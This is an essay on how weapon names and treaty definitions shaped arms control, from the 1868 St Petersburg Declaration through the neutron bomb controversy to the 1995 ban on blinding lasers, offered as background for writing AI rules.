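# How labels and definitions have shaped weapons bans, and what that means for AI rules

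## What do a label and a definition each do in weapons regulation?

Weapons regulation is the part of international law that limits which weapons states may use in war and, in some treaties, which they may build, store or sell. Its modern form dates from 1868, when a group of mostly European governments renounced exploding rifle bullets. Later agreements have banned or restricted expanding bullets, poison gas, landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions. The arguments over these agreements are mostly about suffering and military advantage, but many are about what people call a weapon and how a treaty describes the objects it covers. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same difficulty with wording.

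A label is the name by which the public knows a weapon, such as "neutron bomb" or "killer robot". It usually comes with a framing of the weapon as a particular kind of problem, which might be one of harm to civilians, the military balance or the cost of an arms race. A government that keeps a weapon with an ugly name faces political pressure from parliament, the press and its allies, and may decide that the weapon is not worth keeping. This can happen without agreement on exactly which devices the name covers.

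A definition is the wording in a treaty or statute that determines which objects or acts the rule covers. It matters to lawyers, weapons designers and procurement officers, but it has no force until a rule uses it.

A weapon's legal definition can cover more than its label does, as happened with expanding bullets. The "dum-dum" was named after the Indian town where Britain made it, and by 1899 the name was notorious. The delegates who met at The Hague that year left the name out of their definition, which covered all bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". That included similar bullets Britain was making in its arsenals at home for possible use in Europe. The name still mattered after the treaty. *Humanitarian Calculus*, a Berkeley dissertation on weapons bans between 1868 and 1925, describes how the bullet's pariah status made it a potent subject for propaganda in the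 First World War. The neutron bomb also had a notorious name, but it was never the subject of a treaty.

### The grounds for a ban, and the parts of a treaty

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, supplies two main grounds for banning a weapon. The first, unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers from weapons that injure them more than is needed to put them out of the fight. The second, indiscriminate effect, protects civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, forbids weapons whose nature is to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Kevin Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, adds a third ground, severe and lasting damage to the environment, but notes in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2014) that the threshold is so high that few people argue even cluster munitions reach it.

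The ground for a ban determines what evidence counts. Showing that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering requires evidence from surgeons and wound measurements, while showing that its effects are indiscriminate requires casualty records from villages and fields. Campaigners against cluster munitions relied on casualty records because the wounds differ little from those caused by other fragmentation weapons.

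Neither ground gives a weapons designer much guidance. The law professor Sean Watts argues in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) that the vagueness of these principles has greatly limited their effect. One of his examples is the changing wording of the rule against unnecessary suffering. A declaration drafted at Brussels in 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that somebody must have intended the suffering. The English translation of the 1899 Hague Regulations has "of a nature to cause" instead, which refers to the weapon itself. The 1907 English version went back to "calculated", and Additional Protocol I settled on "of a nature". According to the notes to *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System* (Ruys, 2012), this last wording is usually read to mean that the test is the weapon's objective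 character rather than the user's intention.

States also write rules for particular weapons, and the definition determines which weapons those rules cover. Such a treaty normally sets its scope, then exempts some items, then attaches duties to whatever is left. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, covers weapons designed primarily to set things on fire or to burn people. It exempts armour-piercing shells and similar munitions whose fire effect is "not specifically designed to cause burn injury to persons". Its duties restrict the use of the remaining weapons around civilians, so they don't apply to an exempt shell even if it burns many people.

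Treaties vary as much in the duties they impose as in the weapons they cover. The 1868 agreement covered only use in war. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty forbids using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapon, or helping anyone else to do so. The same definition would restrict an army far more under the 2008 treaty's longer list of duties.

Drafters have three basic ways of setting a scope, and most real definitions mix them.

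A purpose test classifies a device by what it was designed or intended to do, as the incendiary protocol does with the word "designed". A maker can evade the test by declaring and documenting a different purpose for the same device.

A feature test relies on measurable properties, such as weight or the number of parts. A maker can evade it by building a device that does the same harm but falls just outside the stated limits.

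An effects test depends on the harm a thing causes or can cause. A state can evade it by disputing the measurements or blaming the harm on misuse.

The 1899 Hague rule on expanding bullets defines them by their effect and gives design features as examples, such as a hard envelope that leaves part of the core bare or has incisions in it. The American delegation wanted a general ban on needlessly cruel bullets instead, because it thought a precise description would be easy to get around. Other delegates answered that a general principle would be even easier to breach, since nobody had defined excessive injury and belligerents would only trade accusations. Later experience gives some support to both sides. Peter Trobec, a researcher at the European army organisation Finabel, notes in a study of bullet law that some bullets now wound as badly as expanding ones by other technical means, and the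 rule does not cover them. But the rule is still in force, and Watts judges that states have kept to it fairly well.

### A worked example: the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868

In 1863 Russian military engineers built a rifle bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. Four years later they modified it to explode on soft targets too, including people. The Russian government did not want to use this version and did not want anyone else to have it, according to an introductory note in lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Its motives were partly humanitarian, but Russia also had potentially hostile neighbours and was reluctant to drop a new weapon unless they did the same, as the reference site Crimes of War explains. Trobec (2026) adds in *Old Laws, New Bullets* that the Russians also feared an expensive arms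 race.

In 1868, Tsar Alexander II's government circulated a proposal that states give up using "explosive balls" against living targets. The phrase was undefined, and it caused alarm in Vienna. Neue Freie Presse (1868), in *The Emperor of Russia on Cruelty in War*, took it to include artillery shells and called the humanitarian language a pretext. The newspaper argued that most of Russia's guns and some of Prussia's were smooth-bored and fired solid shot, while Austria, France and Britain relied on exploding shells and would be disarming themselves in Russia's favour. The newspaper was hostile and was guessing at Russia's motives, perhaps unfairly, but its worry about the proposal's scope was reasonable.

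Prussia then proposed widening the talks to other weapons, but Britain and France resisted. Britain argued that a broad rule would be unwise because nobody could foresee future weapons. The Swedish delegation agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". Some historians attribute Britain's position to its army, which was the smallest of any great power and relied on better technology to make up for its size.

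Even the narrow ban needed a definition of which bullets it covered. Russia wanted to keep its bullet for destroying wagons and forbid only those that exploded in flesh, so the ban would have depended on a bullet's purpose or effect. That would have been hard to apply in battle, because an army would have needed either bullets that reliably exploded in wood but not in flesh, or soldiers who, under fire, would save their special cartridges for the wagons. The delegates chose a weight threshold instead. The final text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, renounces "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that is explosive or carries a fulminating or inflammable charge.

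The St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gramme limit separated rifle from artillery ammunition, which armies already treated differently. Trobec calls the figure arbitrary, and a wound is no different just above that weight than just below it. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. An artillery shell can disable many men by exploding. A rifle bullet generally hits one man and puts him out of the fight, so an explosion inside his body can only "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". The limit therefore used weight as a proxy for how many people a projectile could hit. An ordinary bullet wounds with the energy of its flight, and Trobec sees the core of the prohibition as the needless addition of explosive energy to that.

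The ban covered exploding rifle bullets, whatever their purpose, because they weighed less than the threshold. These included the Russian wagon bullet and a British one that Major George Fosbery had devised for judging distances in mountains. Artillery shells were heavy enough to be exempt. The ban did not apply to ordinary solid bullets of any weight, or to the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that fired them.

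The artillery powers thus kept everything that had worried the Viennese press. Armies that already had exploding bullets gave up a useful way to find the range and hit ammunition wagons, but this was a small loss. Colonial powers gave up even less, because the declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves and stopped applying if an outsider joined either side. Britain had insisted on that reciprocity. The historian Scott Keefer, whom Trobec quotes, concludes that it left most of humanity outside the protection of a supposedly humanitarian rule.

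States did not keep to the 1868 weight limit. In the First World War Austria-Hungary issued an 8 mm "aiming bullet" with a small explosive charge to mark where shots landed, although the 1868 ban plainly covered it (1914-1918-Online, *Expanding Bullets*, 2015). Aircraft and light armour then gave armies a strong reason to want small explosive rounds, and states bought them in large numbers with little protest. A popular modern example, the 12.7 mm Raufoss round, can pierce a light vehicle and explode inside. It weighs about 43.5 grammes, roughly a ninth of the limit.

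Lawyers have responded by applying different tests to the old rule. On the 1868 wording, a feature test, the Raufoss round is illegal between parties to the declaration. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, prefers a purpose test, which covers only bullets designed for use against people. The round passes because its makers designed it for use against vehicles. The United States takes a similar position. The ICRC applies an effects test, under which it is unlawful to use bullets that explode in the body against people. It fired the Raufoss round into blocks of glycerine soap and concluded that the round would often explode inside a person, and more often if the person wore body armour. Critics replied that the test range of 100 metres was unrealistically short and that the soap was denser than human tissue. The exchange, which Ruys reports in detail, is a good example of how an effects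 test can stall in disputes over how to measure the effects.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the way round it

The ICRC took the dispute to the main standing forum for such questions, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states concluded in Geneva on 10 October 1980 and which came into force in December 1983. The treaty is a framework, with the rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the first four: Protocol I on weapons that injure with fragments, Protocol II on landmines, Protocol III on incendiary weapons and Protocol IV, added in 1995, on blinding lasers. Protocol V, on unexploded munitions left after wars, followed in 2003. This design lets states add a weapon without reopening what they have already agreed, whereas the parties of 1868 had only reserved the right to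 talk again when science produced something new.

The CCW's meetings decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or a single phrase. In 2001 the ICRC's report urged states to suspend production and export of small explosive projectiles that might detonate in the human body until they had been redesigned. The conference's final declaration "took note" of the report and invited states to consider it, but nothing more came of it. By 2006 the ICRC was no longer proposing action there. Watts records that in the same period states also rejected a plan for an international facility to test bullet wounds.

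When governments negotiate a definition by consensus, the wording has to satisfy whichever of them most wants to keep the weapon. In return, the countries that own the weapon stay in the negotiations, and any rule that emerges has their agreement.

States that want a stricter rule can leave the existing negotiations and write a treaty among themselves. They did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, through the Ottawa process, and again for cluster munitions. Five years of effort inside the CCW had failed to secure even a mandate to negotiate a cluster munitions ban. Norway and a handful of partners then opened separate talks in Oslo in February 2007, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. Riordan acknowledges that a number of militarily important states stayed out and that most of the early parties had no cluster munitions to destroy. Supporters argue that the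 ban stigmatises the weapon even for governments that never signed, and Riordan cites the condemnation of Syria's use of it by about 130 countries. If they are right, a definition agreed by some states can also stigmatise a weapon for the rest, as a label does.

### The claim and its rival

One view of this history is that definitions determine which controls are possible. In 1868 a proposal about "explosive balls" looked like a trick to disarm Austria, but one about projectiles under 400 grammes got signatures within months, even though the bullets and the armies were the same. On this view, a drafter can make an agreement possible by finding a line that people can check and that doesn't restrict what states won't give up. Failing to find one can sink a ban that most governments would have liked.

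The rival view is that definitions record what powerful states had already decided. On this view, the limit was set at 400 grammes because armies valued explosive shells and had little interest in exploding bullets. When they later wanted small explosive rounds, they bought them, and lawyers accommodated the change. In Watts's version, whether regulation succeeds depends largely on the weapon itself: how effective and new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, how far it disrupts the military order, and whether doctors can treat the wounds. The crossbow is his early example. By the standard account, a church council condemned it in 1139, and by the fourteenth century it was a fixture of European arsenals. Watts's list also includes notoriety, which leaves some room for labels to matter.

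If definitions settle what is possible, a change of wording should change governments' positions even when the weapon's military value stays the same. If definitions only record decisions, governments that want a weapon should find wording that lets them keep it, or refuse to sign. The 1868 case fits both views. The 400-gramme limit exempted the shells from the ban, but governments might not have banned them anyway.

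## Why did the name "neutron bomb" stop a deployment but not produce a ban?

The neutron bomb was a small American nuclear warhead for battlefield missiles and artillery shells. It became notorious in the summer of 1977, before the army had sent any to Europe, and in April 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production. By then the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty to outlaw the weapon, but the proposal failed, and in 1981 the United States decided to build the warheads. The name "neutron bomb" helped to delay deployment, but nobody settled which warheads it covered, which a ban would have required.

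### What the warhead did

In the 1970s the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks in Central Europe as NATO. NATO relied on some 7,000 short-range nuclear weapons to make up the difference, but many of them would have exploded in West Germany. *Neutron Bomb* (Biddle, 1981) mentions war games in which a "limited" nuclear operation caused five million civilian casualties in West Germany alone. Supporters of the new neutron warhead hoped that a weapon that did less damage around the target would make NATO's nuclear threat easier to believe.

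A fission warhead splits uranium or plutonium atoms and releases most of its energy as blast and heat. An enhanced radiation warhead, the military's term for the neutron bomb, uses a small fission explosion to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion releases a fast neutron that carries about four-fifths of the reaction's energy. In many hydrogen bombs, these neutrons split the atoms of a uranium-238 jacket, which adds to the blast. The neutron bomb has no such jacket, so the neutrons escape, and armour does little to stop them. *How to Calculate Effects of Tactical Low-Yield Enhanced-Radiation and Fission Warheads* (Sandmeier, Battat and Hansen, 1982), from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates that 15 centimetres of steel would only halve the dose to a tank crew.

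According to *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig, 1984), a typical small fission bomb releases 50 percent of its energy as blast, 35 percent as heat, 5 percent as immediate radiation and 10 percent as fallout. For a warhead that gets half its energy from fusion, the shares are 40, 25, 30 and 5 percent. So even the neutron bomb released about two-thirds of its energy as blast and heat. Much higher radiation figures circulated at the time. *The Neutron Warhead*, a 1978 article by Vardamis, an American army officer, repeats a figure of 80 percent, which fits a hypothetical weapon that runs on fusion alone.

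Cochran and colleagues also collected the distances at which three warheads would have particular effects if they exploded 150 metres above the ground. Yield is in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), and the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Warhead | Tank crew disabled at once (8,000 rads) | Tank crew impaired within two hours (650 rads) | Moderate blast damage to city buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
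| 1 kiloton, enhanced radiation | 690 m | 1,100 m | 550 m |
| 1 kiloton, fission | 360 m | 690 m | 610 m |
| 10 kilotons, fission | 690 m | 1,100 m | 1,220 m |

The case for the neutron bomb rested on the first and last rows of the table. It would disable tank crews as far away as a fission warhead of ten times the yield would, but damage buildings over an area about 80 percent smaller. American diplomats claimed 90 percent less damage to nearby civilians and towns. Measured by area, the Los Alamos figures show that claim was about right for burns and a little high for blast. Second-degree burns would reach 570 metres instead of 2,100, and blast strong enough to cause serious casualties would reach 500 metres instead of 1,350.

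Compared with a fission warhead of the same yield, though, the neutron bomb damaged buildings over only a slightly shorter distance, 550 metres instead of 610. Most of the reduction in building damage came from using a smaller explosion, which the extra neutrons made possible.

The buildings near the target would not have survived either. The zone of blast damage covered nearly two-thirds of the area in which tank crews would be immediately disabled. People would have died among largely undamaged houses only in a ring outside that zone. The ring was wider for people without armour around them, and its width also depended on how high the warhead exploded. Samuel Cohen, the weapons scientist who conceived the warhead in 1958, wanted it to explode about 3,000 feet up to keep the blast off the ground, but Pentagon fact sheets gave 100 feet as the best height. General Niles Fulwyler, who headed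 the Army's nuclear policy unit, told Biddle that an observer at a distance "could not tell the difference from a standard fission weapon".

An army would also have needed many neutron warheads. Computer war games at the Livermore weapons laboratory suggested that stopping one Soviet armoured division would take 10 to 40 fission warheads, or about half as many neutron warheads.

### One warhead, several names

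The phrase "neutron bomb" had been in use for eighteen years when it became famous. *U.S. News & World Report* used it in 1959, calling the weapon a "death ray" that would kill people with radiation "while leaving machines and buildings undamaged". Congress openly debated the idea in the early 1960s, and the weapons laboratories tested a device in 1962. The army fielded a neutron warhead for a few months, on an anti-missile rocket called Sprint, before retiring it in 1975. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), the fullest account of the affair, dates the controversy from 6 June 1977.

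That morning *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Walter Pincus headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". ERDA, the Energy Research and Development Administration, developed American nuclear weapons. Pincus reported that the country was about to make its first battlefield nuclear weapon "specifically designed to kill people through the release of neutrons". His description of the design was accurate, but it made the difference from older warheads sound larger than it was. Cochran and colleagues point out that immediate radiation is also the main battlefield effect of fission warheads, since it disables tank crews well beyond the distance at which blast damages the tanks.

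The word "buried" in the headline may have done as much harm as "killer". A *Post* story on 21 June reported that neither Carter nor his defence secretary, Harold Brown, had known the money was in the budget they reviewed. Senator Mark Hatfield, who led the opposition in the Senate, complained that no president had ever approved the weapon, although Gerald Ford had signed the request for funds in November 1976. Congress had also heard public testimony on it early in 1977, and American officials had described the plan to NATO. The historian Sherri Wasserman, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, concludes that Pincus revealed nothing officials had hidden. Brown believed that without the articles the warheads "would have been deployed and nobody would have noticed".

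Events before 1977 support Brown. The name and the "death ray" description had been in print since 1959 without stopping tests or the Sprint deployment. The difference in 1977 was a front-page story about a weapon meant for inhabited parts of Europe, published before Congress had voted on the money.

Other newspapers took up the theme. *The New York Times* called the weapon "a virtual death ray", and *The Boston Globe* said it showed the "moral idiocy" of military technocrats. A *Post* editorial compared it to chemical and biological weapons. Demonstrators threw vials of blood at the Pentagon's entrance. The charge that lasted longest was that the bomb killed people and preserved property, which made it the ideal capitalist weapon. Nikita Khrushchev had made the same point years earlier, when he compared its advocates to robbers who want to kill a man without staining his suit so they can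 steal it. American diplomats at NATO answered the charge by calling the bomb the perfect communist weapon, since it would kill the capitalists and preserve the means of production.

The Pentagon's own term, "enhanced radiation" weapon, did not help, because it named the frightening half of the trade-off and left out the reassuring half. Vardamis observes that officials could as truthfully have called it a "reduced blast" warhead. The *Post* adopted the official term on 1 July 1977, in an article that quoted an Army publication on how radiation kills. By the following spring both phrases were in use. The American delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva spoke of the "reduced blast and enhanced radiation weapon", and the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) also used both.

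Soviet diplomats called the neutron bomb the "nuclear neutron weapon", keeping the notorious word "neutron" and adding "nuclear". The addition suited their complaint that the West was passing the bomb off as "tactical" and "harmless". The United Nations (1979) avoided choosing a name by heading a chapter of its disarmament yearbook for 1978 "Nuclear neutron weapon or reduced blast and enhanced radiation weapon".

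Some American officials also believed the popular version. In a 1990 interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, a former official at the embassy in The Hague described the weapon as an artillery shell containing "expended uranium" that could kill everyone in a house without damaging much. He was wrong about both the material and the damage, even though he had served in the Netherlands, where the weapon had been a serious political problem.

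### From the headline to the deferral

In August 1977, after two months of "killer warhead" headlines, Americans still favoured building the weapon by 44 percent to 37. Support then fell, and by 1978 polls showed up to 47 percent against. It is hard to credit the change to the name alone, because the same months brought mass protests in Europe, a Soviet campaign and visible indecision by the president. A Cato Institute paper from early in Ronald Reagan's presidency described informed American opinion as about evenly divided, which suggests that the hostility did not last.

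Congress was also closely divided. In July 1977, after a closed session, the Senate voted 43 to 42 to let the president decide on production. Carter told reporters on 12 July that the weapon was not a new concept and "ought to be one of our options". Congress approved the money that November. It also required Carter to submit any production decision to both houses, which could veto it, according to Ted Weiss, the New York congressman who led the House opposition.

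The weapon was of little use to NATO unless a European country would accept it. Carter wanted the allies to commit to deployment before he committed to production, and the allies wanted him to go first. This was a change from earlier practice. Seymour Weiss, a former State Department official, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* in April 1978 that the United States had put thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe without ever asking the allies whether it should make them. On the same programme, Richard Burt, the *New York Times* reporter who had followed the story most closely, said European leaders wanted to tell their critics that they disliked the weapon too but had to go along with the Americans. Carter thought that rich and mature allies should accept their share of the political criticism.

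West Germany mattered most because it was the most likely place for the warheads. Its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, supported the idea in private but refused to let Germany be the only country to take them. James Goodby, who worked on European affairs at the State Department, told ADST that the negotiators found a way around this. The United States would announce that it was producing the warhead, and NATO would offer not to deploy it if the Soviet Union gave up something in return, perhaps some tanks or the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. If Moscow refused, deployment would go ahead. Governments that disliked the plan, such as the Dutch, could keep quiet while NATO's secretary general announced it on everyone's behalf.

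The allies were due to meet on 20 March 1978. The Friday before, Carter was sent a memorandum that Goodby had helped to draft, explaining what would happen. Carter spent the weekend in Georgia and cancelled the meeting. Goodby thought Carter had not realised until then how close a decision was. Carter reportedly found the European assurances vague, and by late March he was leaning towards scrapping the weapon altogether. Burt's newspaper then reported that Carter had decided against production. Schmidt sent an urgent cable, members of Congress protested, and Carter's advisers talked him into a softer decision. On 7 April he announced, "I have decided to defer production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects." He added that the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint.

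Participants disagree about Carter's motives. One American diplomat repeated to ADST a story that Carter prayed over the matter and woke up convinced that the weapon was immoral. Another heard from a White House aide that Carter believed the Germans were about to back out and wanted to do so first. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, used newly declassified files to challenge both explanations. He argues that Carter doubted the weapon's military value, because any use of it could escalate into all-out nuclear war, and concluded that it wasn't worth the political damage. The files do undercut the idea that Carter found the weapon especially immoral, since he let work on the components go ahead. They are less clear about Europe's role. In August 1978 Carter told his national security adviser that he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept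 them", which suggests he was still waiting for the allies.

On any of these accounts, the bad name mattered because it made the weapon embarrassing to ask for. An ordinary replacement warhead would not have needed a public request from Bonn or a plan to spread the blame. Without the long argument over who should go first, Carter would have had much less time to change his mind.

The deferral did the most damage in Bonn, where Schmidt told American visitors he had threatened to resign to win his government's agreement. Other allies were less upset. Burt thought the Dutch and Norwegian governments were probably relieved, and Owen, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons*, recalls praising the postponement as British foreign secretary in 1978.

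### The Soviet draft convention

The Soviet Union had been seeking a more permanent commitment. In December 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed in *Pravda* that both sides renounce the neutron bomb. On 9 March 1978, eleven days before NATO was to meet, the Soviet Union and seven allies submitted a draft treaty to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

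The draft treaty had six short articles and was to last indefinitely. In the first article, each party promised "not to produce, stockpile, deploy anywhere or use nuclear neutron weapons", a far broader set of duties than the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had imposed. The drafters formed the term "nuclear neutron weapons" by adding a word to a label from the newspapers. They used it in the title, the preamble and the first article but never defined it, whether by yield, share of radiation or type of design.

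Enforcement was equally weak. Each state would check on the others with its own "national technical means" (satellites and similar surveillance) and could take complaints to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. Satellites can find missile launchers but can't show which kind of warhead is inside a missile, and the neutron warhead was going into the same Lance missiles and eight-inch artillery shells that already carried fission warheads.

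The Soviet case depended on treating the weapon as something new. The preamble spoke of "new types of weapons of mass destruction", and the Soviet delegation put the bomb on a par with biological and chemical weapons. It argued that preventing a weapon was easier than getting rid of it once states had it. The United States replied that the warhead was a nuclear weapon, already covered by the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, and that neither its physics nor its intended use was new. Britain's delegation later said the warhead was "by no possible definition" anything other than a nuclear weapon.

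The other American objection was that, if that was right, the neutron bomb belonged in talks on nuclear weapons generally. The Soviet draft would have banned a weapon aimed at Soviet tanks, but not the tanks themselves or the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying. Carter wanted to negotiate on all short-range nuclear weapons in Europe together. The Soviet news agency TASS insisted that the SS-20 had "no relation" to the neutron bomb. When Brezhnev offered not to build neutron bombs if the Americans did not, Carter dismissed the offer because the Soviet Union faced no threat of a massed tank attack and so had no use for the weapon.

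The American delegation called the draft propaganda, and its timing and lack of a definition give that view some support. A government that expected serious negotiations would probably have said what it wanted to ban. But an opening draft can leave details for later, and the Soviet delegation asked for joint work on an agreed text. Since the United States would not negotiate over this weapon alone, nobody found out what definition Moscow would have accepted.

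The Soviet Union tried again at the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament that summer. The United Nations' *Parts of the Programme of Action as Discussed and Amended* (1978), a working text of 21 June, includes a Soviet paragraph in square brackets, which showed that the wording had not been agreed. The paragraph called for action to rule out neutron weapons "once and for all" and predicted that the first type would lead to others with more destructive power and a reach beyond a single continent. That made the category even vaguer, because every hydrogen bomb produces neutrons and it was no longer clear whether the ban would apply only to small battlefield warheads. The session's final document did not mention neutron weapons.

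### Could anyone have drawn the line?

The obvious way for a treaty to define a neutron bomb was by the share of energy it releases as immediate radiation, which is about 30 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a small fission bomb. But designers can vary this share continuously by changing the mix of fission and fusion, so if a treaty had set the limit at, say, 15 percent, they could have built a warhead just under it. Checking compliance would have been even harder. In 1868 anybody with scales could tell whether a projectile weighed less than 400 grammes, but to check a radiation share, an inspector would need the other side's secret design data or measurements from a test explosion.

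A limit based on yield would have been simpler, but it would have covered many other weapons. The United States had tested warheads of under a kiloton by 1951. Sweden came close to this position when it equated the neutron bomb with other "mini-nuclear" weapons because both might make a nuclear war easier to start. Nigeria similarly argued that the weapon was dangerous because it blurred the boundary between conventional and nuclear war, not because it was more inhumane than larger bombs. These arguments support a ban on small nuclear warheads in general, which would have included weapons that both alliances already had. The Soviet draft did not cover those weapons.

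Another test, suggested by the popular description of the bomb, is whether a weapon's radiation kills people farther away than its blast destroys buildings. The result depends on which radiation dose the drafters pick. At 8,000 rads, which disables a tank crew at once, only the neutron warhead passes of the three warheads compared. At 650 rads, which impairs a crew within two hours, the 1-kiloton fission warhead passes too, because its radiation reaches 690 metres and its blast damage reaches 610.

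The reason is that radiation matters more in small nuclear explosions, whatever the warhead's design. Air weakens a blast wave only slightly but absorbs neutrons strongly, so as yields rise, the blast's range grows faster than the radiation's. The National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) describes initial radiation as an important cause of casualties only in explosions below 10 kilotons, whether or not the warhead is a neutron bomb.

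A ban could have used Pincus's phrase about a weapon designed to kill people with neutrons as a purpose test. The Pentagon would have answered that it had designed the warhead to stop tanks while sparing nearby towns, and both descriptions were true. A broad ban on enhanced radiation would also have covered warheads for shooting down incoming missiles. That had been Sprint's purpose, and Livermore was still developing such warheads in the 1980s.

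Even with a perfect definition, a ban would have needed a justification, and the usual humanitarian grounds fitted badly. The 10-kiloton fission warhead gave tank crews the same doses at the same distances, so the neutron bomb could hardly be condemned for the radiation deaths alone. The neutron bomb would also have harmed fewer civilians nearby, and banning it would have left the more destructive warhead in service. The better argument was that a president might actually use a less destructive nuclear weapon. Viola attributed Carter's own doubts to this worry, but it concerned how leaders would behave in a crisis, which no measurement of the warhead could settle. Vardamis, who took the worry seriously, noted the counter-argument that any decision to use a nuclear weapon would be so momentous that the type would hardly matter.

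### What the deferral left open

Carter had deferred only the enhanced radiation part of the programme. In the same announcement he told the Pentagon to go ahead with new warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch gun, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements". On 18 October 1978 he approved production of these warheads in a form that could be turned into neutron weapons by adding a special component. He also ordered some, but not all, of that component's parts.

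A ban on producing neutron bombs might not have covered this arrangement, because a fission warhead, most of a component and a plan to join them are not a neutron bomb. Viola considers the arrangement production in all but name, starting in 1978. In March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss that "we are still building the neutron bomb", including containers for its tritium.

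Reagan avoided the argument that had defeated Carter by ordering production without asking the allies to commit to anything and keeping the warheads in the United States. Opponents in Congress had little chance of stopping him. In the summer of 1981 the House rejected Weiss's amendment to remove the money by 293 votes to 88. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced the decision on 10 August 1981 and said that the weapons could be overseas within hours, according to EBSCO's *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs*. European leaders complained that nobody had consulted them, although Secretary of State Alexander Haig had promised in February that Washington would. But Schmidt and NATO's secretary general endorsed the decision, which required no commitment from them.

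The name remained sensitive for a long time. Reagan's directive, NSDD 7, was entirely secret until 2008, when officials released a version authorising the production and stockpiling of "[deleted] weapons". Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst quoted in FAS (2012), thinks the missing words are almost certainly "enhanced radiation".

Without a treaty, other countries were free to build the weapon. France revealed in 1978 that it was considering a neutron bomb, began production in 1982 and cancelled the programme in 1986. The Soviet Union ran tests in the early 1980s to simulate the effects of the American weapon. According to a CIA report from 2000, Russia inherited from that work a warhead of about a third of a kiloton with tailored radiation and little effect on its surroundings. By then Russia had the weaker conventional army and reason to fear a war on its own territory.

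The United States eventually gave up its neutron warheads because the threat of a Soviet tank attack had faded. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer realistic and that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. He did this unilaterally, without a treaty. The order defined the weapons by range and launch method, so it covered both fission and enhanced radiation warheads, and nobody had to decide which were neutron bombs. Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas dismantled the last American nuclear artillery shell, a W79 from the eight-inch neutron programme, in 2003.

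## What did the 1995 ban on blinding lasers forbid, and what did it permit?

Few people had heard of blinding lasers when opponents began campaigning against them, but the campaign ended with a treaty that defined the weapon. Opponents of the neutron bomb had a famous name for it but no definition. Governments adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, at a conference in Vienna to review the CCW. Its four short articles forbid states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. States may still manufacture such weapons. They may also dazzle soldiers temporarily, attack optical sights and use rangefinders that could blind somebody by accident. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998 and has 130 parties, according to lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995* (1995).

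The drafters' main difficulty was that a laser built for another purpose can cause the same injury as one built to blind people. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, and binoculars make the effect worse by gathering more light. Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the mid-1960s, and many of these rangefinders work at wavelengths that reach the retina, including the one on the American M1 tank (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*).

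### How blinding lasers reached the agenda

Sweden proposed a ban in 1973 without success. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross that would have condemned the use of lasers against people as a cause of unnecessary suffering. The fullest account of what followed is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part. She recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. A few states that were interested in them objected, and the conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

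In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer signed a memorandum, available in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, that found antipersonnel lasers lawful. W. Hays Parks, who prepared it, argued that lawyers should compare a weapon's injuries with those a soldier already risks on the same battlefield. Bullets, mines and shell fragments had permanently blinded soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. These weapons also often killed, so Parks considered a laser wound more humane. He saw no duty to design weapons whose effects ended with the war. His best argument was that if a crew could lawfully point a laser at a tank and blind the soldiers riding on it, it should also be lawful to aim one at a soldier walking ten metres away.

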